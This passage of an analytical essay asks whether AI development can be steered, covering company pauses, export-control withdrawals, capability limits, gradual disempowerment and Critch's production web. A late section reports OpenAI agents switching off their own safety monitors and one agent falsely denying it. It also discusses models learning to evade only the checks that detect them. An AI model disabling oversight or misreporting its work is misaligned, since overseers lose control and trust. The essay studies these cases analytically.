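If the August pause ran its full two weeks, the two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year, and neither stopped all of the company's work. They slowed development a little and did more to change how OpenAI trains its models, but they did not change the kind of AI it is trying to build. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also said that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases, structured arguments from evidence like those in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

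OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If that is true, competition left its managers some freedom, which counts against the idea that a company must always go as fast as it can. But they also had selfish reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents had entered government websites without permission, and the industry was under pressure to answer for its models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Giving up a few weeks to keep the trust of customers and officials is much what Dafoe's theory would predict.

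A joint pause would harm each company less, because its rivals would stop too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea at a staff meeting in September, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI then paused alone.

Anthropic slowed down separately. On 30 November Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI and said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more powerful successors without human involvement.

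A fixed wait slows development more when new models follow one another quickly. If a company produced a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would reduce its output from about four models a year to three and a half. If AI cut the work to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace. The rule therefore has little effect now but would slow development most in the situation that Amodei fears, if Anthropic kept to it while competitors did not.

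### An order and a ballot

The American government can act faster than any of these companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's order on the subject describes a voluntary framework.

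The withdrawal lasted 19 days. It changed how quickly two products reached people but, as far as anyone has shown, not what Anthropic built afterwards. It still bears on the claim that nobody controls the course of AI, because officials removed a leading company's best products from the market and could have kept them off it for longer. A lack of will, or fear of falling behind, held them back more than a lack of power did, although they could not have given the same order to a developer in China.

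On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. The votes were a change of direction for the towns concerned, and they came when Hughes would have recommended, before a data centre and its jobs had given people a reason to keep it.

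The votes have so far had no measured effect on the direction or speed of AI development as a whole. A company that one county refuses can apply to another. If refusals made suitable sites scarce, they would slow construction but might not change the technology. Opponents have complained mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so a company could win many of them over with a cleaner building and run the same models in it.

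### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more general limit, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under its two principles, AI companies should agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability, and they should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

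OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

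A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would score 4, and one that gave each a probability of 1/2 would score 2. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a score that no company's model may go below.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's scores and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop at the agreed score but keep training the model to complete longer and harder tasks. The limit would then change the direction of development, though not in the way OpenAI intends. It might make AI harder to control if it encouraged companies to build persistent agents instead of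 better predictors.

For now, the proposal has changed neither the direction nor the speed of AI. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is true of the present text, which sets no first threshold and no penalty for passing it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so even a working agreement would probably govern how fast companies go and what they must prove along the way. But Downes dismisses the underlying idea too quickly, because rivals who want to slow down together need a common measure before they can check on one another. Argentina and Brazil could trust their nuclear agreement because each let inspectors into its own plants, whereas Altman and Brockman have not said who would inspect OpenAI.

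## What the theories explain about AI systems that act on their own

The pauses and limits that AI companies have proposed respond partly to a danger that Ellul, Winner and Hughes did not have to consider, because the systems they wrote about had no goals. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, can keep working towards an outcome and try another method when one fails. It can therefore be goal-directed, unlike a road network.

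When an AI system causes harm, the cause may lie in the model, in the organisation that runs it, or in the wider economy. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims, and the agent refuses too many valid ones. The model may have learned in training that a refusal closes a case quickly. The insurer's managers may be judging the agent by the number of cases it closes. Or insurers that pay generously may be losing customers to cheaper rivals. Retraining the model will solve the problem if the training caused it, but not if the managers want more refusals or if competition would ruin an insurer that paid valid claims. The older theories are about organisations and economies, so they are most useful when the model does what its owner asks and the result is still harmful.

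### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever turned against them. The argument goes as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
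3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can spread to the rest.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or change outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

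The argument rests mostly on the idea that people are safer when others need them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyer has earned some too. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideas have been limited too, because a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it.

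Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and ordinary people receive 80. AI then raises output to 1,000, and people's share falls to 20 per cent. They are much richer, with 200 units, but they are relatively disempowered because others decide how to use the remaining 800. If their share fell to 5 per cent, they would have only 50 units and might also have to bid against AI companies for land and energy. They could then be absolutely disempowered, unable to afford necessities in a very rich economy.

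People might notice the danger late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete. Families and firms may also stop paying for training in skills they expect machines to have soon, which would leave fewer skilled people and increase the need for machines.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot provides a small real-life example of the cultural part of the argument. In early 2023 it sometimes behaved as an emotional and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread because people found it interesting and models could easily reproduce it. Nobody wanted it to spread, and the character did not need a wish to survive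 in order to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money to replace lost wages, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. This warning is reasonable, but the history of oil states, which they cite, is more mixed than they suggest. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a firm democracy, partly because it had democratic institutions before it found the oil. However, Norway still needs its people's work, so we cannot infer from its history how a state that did not need that work would act.

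Workers could lose influence without humanity as a whole losing it. If wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the machines, so the early result might be a small group with enormous power. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too, because AI systems would make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to oversee. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument about why owners would let it happen.

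### Automated firms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already suggested such an argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find it can direct their staff by itself. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, in what Critch calls a production web. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and the courts see no harm to consumers because goods are so cheap. By the time people realise the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, water and other things people need to live.

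Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so the strict countries relax theirs.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it resumes after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, argued that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, explains these outcomes better than the conduct of particular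 firms.

This is close to autonomy without intention, but Critch changes who acts, while the test for autonomy changes what they want. The difference matters in another of Critch's stories, in which two countries each threaten to destroy the other if attacked. In one version, a computer retaliates automatically after a false alarm, and in the other, officers retaliate because they have orders to. Critch treats these as the same process, which is true only if the officers obey. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged that an alarm was false, so he did not report an attack. A person in the loop can change the outcome if they have the freedom and time to use their judgement.

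The production web raises a similar difficulty. If each company's software served its shareholders, it could compete hard and still pay them profits, which they would spend on food. The companies would then have no obvious reason to stop supplying what their owners want. One possible answer is that consulting the owners takes time. A board that reviews every large decision will lose business to a rival whose board does not, so it lets the software act without approval. The software is still following the board's instructions, but the directors know less and less about what their company is doing.

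Whether this would happen depends on how much the consultation slows a firm's growth. If it cuts growth from 5 to 4.9 per cent a year, firms that skip it will need about 4,600 years to go from a tenth of total output to nine-tenths. If it cuts growth from 30 to 20 per cent, they will need about 55. Critch's story is therefore much more plausible in a very fast economy in which people have become a serious bottleneck. A method of oversight that barely slowed growth would remove most of the pressure to skip consultation, even if firms competed as hard as before.

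Critch says we could prevent such an outcome by giving the agents better goals or by making competition less intense, and he recommends doing both. He also warns against treating the process itself as an agent.

### Adaptation and selection

Both accounts rely mainly on selection. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who do not. This is Dafoe's mechanism, and it has the same limits. In particular, it explains nothing where keeping people involved is only a small competitive disadvantage.

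Winner's reverse adaptation, in which people change their ends to suit their means, also occurs early on. Musicians do this when they write songs to suit a recommendation algorithm, and a parliament would do it if it drafted laws mainly for software to read. But reverse adaptation requires people who still have ends to adjust. In Critch's story, the companies' aims are patterns that developers trained into the software when it was new. Once the managers are gone, the software may keep pursuing those aims after they have stopped being useful to anyone.

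This affects the remedy Winner hoped for, which was that people who were sleepwalking would wake up and change the systems they had built. That could work while managers and officials still make the decisions, but it would come too late if they no longer had any to make.

### Would people just let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios are technologically deterministic and omit most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would reduce it, and they depict people as onlookers.

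Jedlička lists several missing mechanisms. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, so a false rumour about job losses could have as much effect as a true one. Some organise to resist technology, as the Luddites did in 1811, and people who earn their living from AI would organise against them. Early decisions, such as whether companies let anyone download their models, may be hard to reverse. AI is unlikely to affect the United States, the European Union and China in the same way, because their institutions are so different. People may also grow attached to AI companions or resent AI that restricts their freedom.

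Jedlička derives what he calls a social singularity from these mechanisms. A technological singularity is a point at which AI begins to advance explosively. A social singularity would occur if people's expectation of that point caused an upheaval large enough to redirect AI. This could happen before the technology arrived, so forecasting a disaster could prevent it.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say that companies and governments have reasons to adopt AI, not that AI develops by a logic of its own. They discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but claim that these will lose their force as AI replaces the people who take part in them. The Luddites are also an awkward precedent for Jedlička, who admits that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

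The disagreement is largely about timing. In 2023 American screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after striking for nearly five months. The strike worked because the studios still needed their scripts. If people resist while employers and governments depend on them, Jedlička may be right that history will branch, but if rising wages keep them content until machines can replace them, they may resist too late. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. His mechanisms show that other outcomes are possible, but he does not estimate how likely each one is.

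Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object more broadly to treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control. They explicitly reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future.

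"AI as Normal Technology" separates new methods, such as language models, from useful products and from people's decisions to adopt them. Each stage has its own pace, so the essay predicts that large economic effects will take decades even if the methods improve quickly. The slow spread of electric motors through American factories is a good precedent. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute this prediction, because it is evidence about methods and gives little indication of how quickly hospitals or law firms will change. But AI agents can already do much more on their own than they could when the essay appeared in April 2025, which makes the description of AI as simply a tool less accurate.

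Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, with more jobs consisting of supervising AI. This is their main disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues. Slow adoption does not settle it, because people can lose influence slowly. The answer depends on whether supervisors can still reject the AI's proposals once doing so has become expensive.

The two sides also recommend different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That is a good reason to prefer measures that would be useful whichever side is right, such as keeping people on staff who can do a job without AI.

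### AI that helps to build AI

Ellul thought that technique grows out of its own results and that human intervention is incidental. AI that helps build its successors is the best available test of this idea. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September and speeds up development of the next model.

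That figure does not mean that Claude does 90 per cent of the work of making a new model. Suppose writing code used to take 40 per cent of the development time, and the rest went on tasks such as running experiments, waiting for training to finish and deciding what to try next. If AI now does nine-tenths of the coding almost instantly, it saves 36 per cent of the total time, and development goes about 1.6 times as fast.

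For growth to feed on itself, each model has to make the next one quicker to develop than it was itself. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, the times are 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on. However many models there are, the total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. In practice, something else, such as the supply of chips, would slow the process before then. But if AI cuts the time from 12 months to 8 and later models bring no further saving, the company keeps producing a new model every 8 months. A high share of AI-written code can occur in either case, so the time between comparable models is better evidence of whether growth is feeding on itself.

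Ellul argued that technical solutions create problems that people try to solve with more technology, and this part of his account fits AI agents very well. Companies built agents that sometimes misbehaved, then built monitoring software to catch them. When some agents weakened the monitors, OpenAI began developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

Ellul's stronger claim, that people are incidental, does not fit AI development so far. People still decide to pay for a training run, and they can stop one, as OpenAI did in September. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a post in which Dario Amodei said that letting AI build successive models with too little supervision could make their abilities advance faster than people can control them or adapt. He wants people to keep supervising the work. Anthropic's delay in training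 its next model shows managers can still slow the process down.

People could become incidental without anyone removing them. An engineer who approves thousands of lines of AI-written code a day, and rarely rejects any, would be close to Ellul's "device for recording effects and results". The share of proposals that people reject or change, and whether they can explain why, would therefore be a better measure of people's role than the share of code that AI writes. Outsiders could help check this. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which in Amodei's plan includes offices, badges and company laptops. If the companies agreed on a limit on AI's abilities, these evaluators could also check whether they were keeping to it.

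### Giving up control by choice

People may also hand over decisions because they think AI will make better ones. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The usual comparison is with self-driving cars. If they are clearly safer than human drivers, the argument goes, people should drive much less, and the same reasoning applies to medicine or disaster prevention.

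Mills cites several remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems might come to lead research and give orders to human scientists. Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wants people to have agency over the future.

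Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. According to Castro, Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

Amodei's distinction is useful, and he refuses to put efficiency first, a refusal Ellul thought modern people could no longer make. But AI can end up governing by completing many separate tasks. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still vote on every law but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Each request would be a task in Amodei's sense. Nobody would have decided that AI should govern, so this would be a case of technological drift.

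A better test of a technology's autonomy is whether people can reverse the decision to use it. A passenger who dislikes a self-driving taxi can get out and take a bus. A country that let AI decide all its court cases for thirty years would have few experienced judges left, and could not easily return to human courts even if most voters wanted to. By this test, the AI courts would have very little autonomy at first, because their use would depend on what people wanted, but they would gain autonomy as experienced judges became scarce. To keep that choice open, a government could have human judges continue to decide a share of cases, even if they were slower.

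Competition also makes choices about AI less free. In another interview that Mills cites, Amodei argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A government in that position would still have a choice, but its adversaries' weapons would make going without them very dangerous.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. If he is right, the companies' products are alike even though their leaders describe very different futures. This would be some evidence that the direction of AI depends little on their philosophies. The evidence would be weak, though, because their public statements may not reflect what they want, and all of them want customers.

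### The agents that weakened their monitors

In these examples, the AI could be entirely obedient. That was less clear in two incidents OpenAI described in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Earlier, while searching old messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent had received an instruction not to send messages, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitor to make the code match an example, then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

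Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

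If drift is the explanation, no person or model was trying to weaken oversight. Agents change many files, and some contain monitors. Agents should therefore remove monitors about as often as other parts that a task does not need. Drift would be a good explanation if they removed 4 monitors and 4 comparable parts in every 1,000 jobs, but 40 monitors and 4 comparable parts would call for a different one. The remedy for drift is clearer instructions and monitoring that stays on unless somebody deliberately turns it off.

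On an organisational explanation, OpenAI is mainly at fault because it let agents change the software meant to monitor them, and perhaps rewarded finished work more than careful work. Such incidents should then be most common in teams that give agents broad permissions, and other companies' models should behave similarly under the same conditions. The remedy is to prevent agents from changing the monitoring software and require a named person to approve any change to it.

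A goal explanation places the cause in the model. Training may have taught it to pursue some outcome so persistently that it treats a monitor as an obstacle. In that case, we would expect it to weaken monitors more often when they interfere with its work, and it may try another method if engineers block the first. The remedy is to change how the company trains the model, test it in unfamiliar situations, and restrict what it can do until the tests are convincing.

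The published facts support each explanation to some degree. The misread instruction about messages looks like careless instruction-following, and agents could weaken their monitors only because OpenAI had given them enough access. The false denial is the best evidence for a goal, but a model can also give a false account of its work by mistake. Even over-persistence implies a goal in a modest sense, because the agent is trying to finish a repair, though it may have no aim of escaping supervision. "Benign" describes the agent's aim, and an agent with a harmless aim can still disable an alarm.

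The explanations differ most in what they imply about correcting a model. Suppose agents weaken monitors 100 times a month and a check catches 80 cases. The company trains the model not to do this, and the next month the check catches 8. If the model has changed and the check works as well as before, there were about 10 cases. But if the model has learned to avoid only what the check detects, there could still be 100. To tell which happened, the company needs another check that it did not use in training.

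Drift does not adapt to correction in this way. A toll may shift a traffic jam to another road, but the jam will not form only where the council has no cameras. A driver might well slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it, because the driver has goals and knows about the camera. Winner and Hughes explained how organisations resist reform, but they did not have to consider whether a machine had learned to pass its inspection.

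### Mistaking momentum for a will, and a will for momentum

People can mistake the momentum of such systems for a will. Someone who says that AI wants to take over the economy, when companies are buying it to cut costs, is likely to worry about the character of the models and ignore the companies. Even a perfectly obedient model would not prevent Critch's production web if company boards kept telling it to act without consulting them.

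The other mistake is to attribute a system's behavior to momentum alone when the system has a goal. Heystee comes close to this in applying Ellul to AI. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom worry that a superintelligent machine might pursue an aim that harms people, for instance by turning the planet into a paperclip factory. Heystee answers that the danger is already here, because society already pursues efficiency instead of human ends. Bostrom's problem is still different from Ellul's, though this may be a fair criticism of society. Technique as Ellul describes it would lose its force if people stopped valuing efficiency, while a machine with its own aim might keep pursuing that aim.

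The best way to find the cause is to change one level and keep the others the same. If a company replaces its model with one from a different developer and the same failures continue, the cause is probably the organisation or the market. If a model behaves the same way in several companies with different rules and incentives, the cause is more likely the model. If a government imposes a limit on all the companies at once and the behaviour stops, competition was probably sustaining it. These comparisons are imperfect, since developers often train their models in similar ways and on similar data.

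Under Jonathan Bennett's condition for having a goal, an agent that removes a monitor by several different methods, depending on what engineers have blocked, gives much better evidence of a goal than one that always removes it because it copies the same faulty example. The copying agent has one fixed response, and correcting the example will stop it.

Concealment is also evidence of a goal, but the goal may not belong to the machine. From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions when it detected a laboratory test. The company's engineers, not the cars, wanted to pass the test. If regulators had corrected only the software, the people who ordered it would have stayed in place. With an AI agent, investigators also have to consider that the model may have learned the behaviour in training without anyone ordering it.
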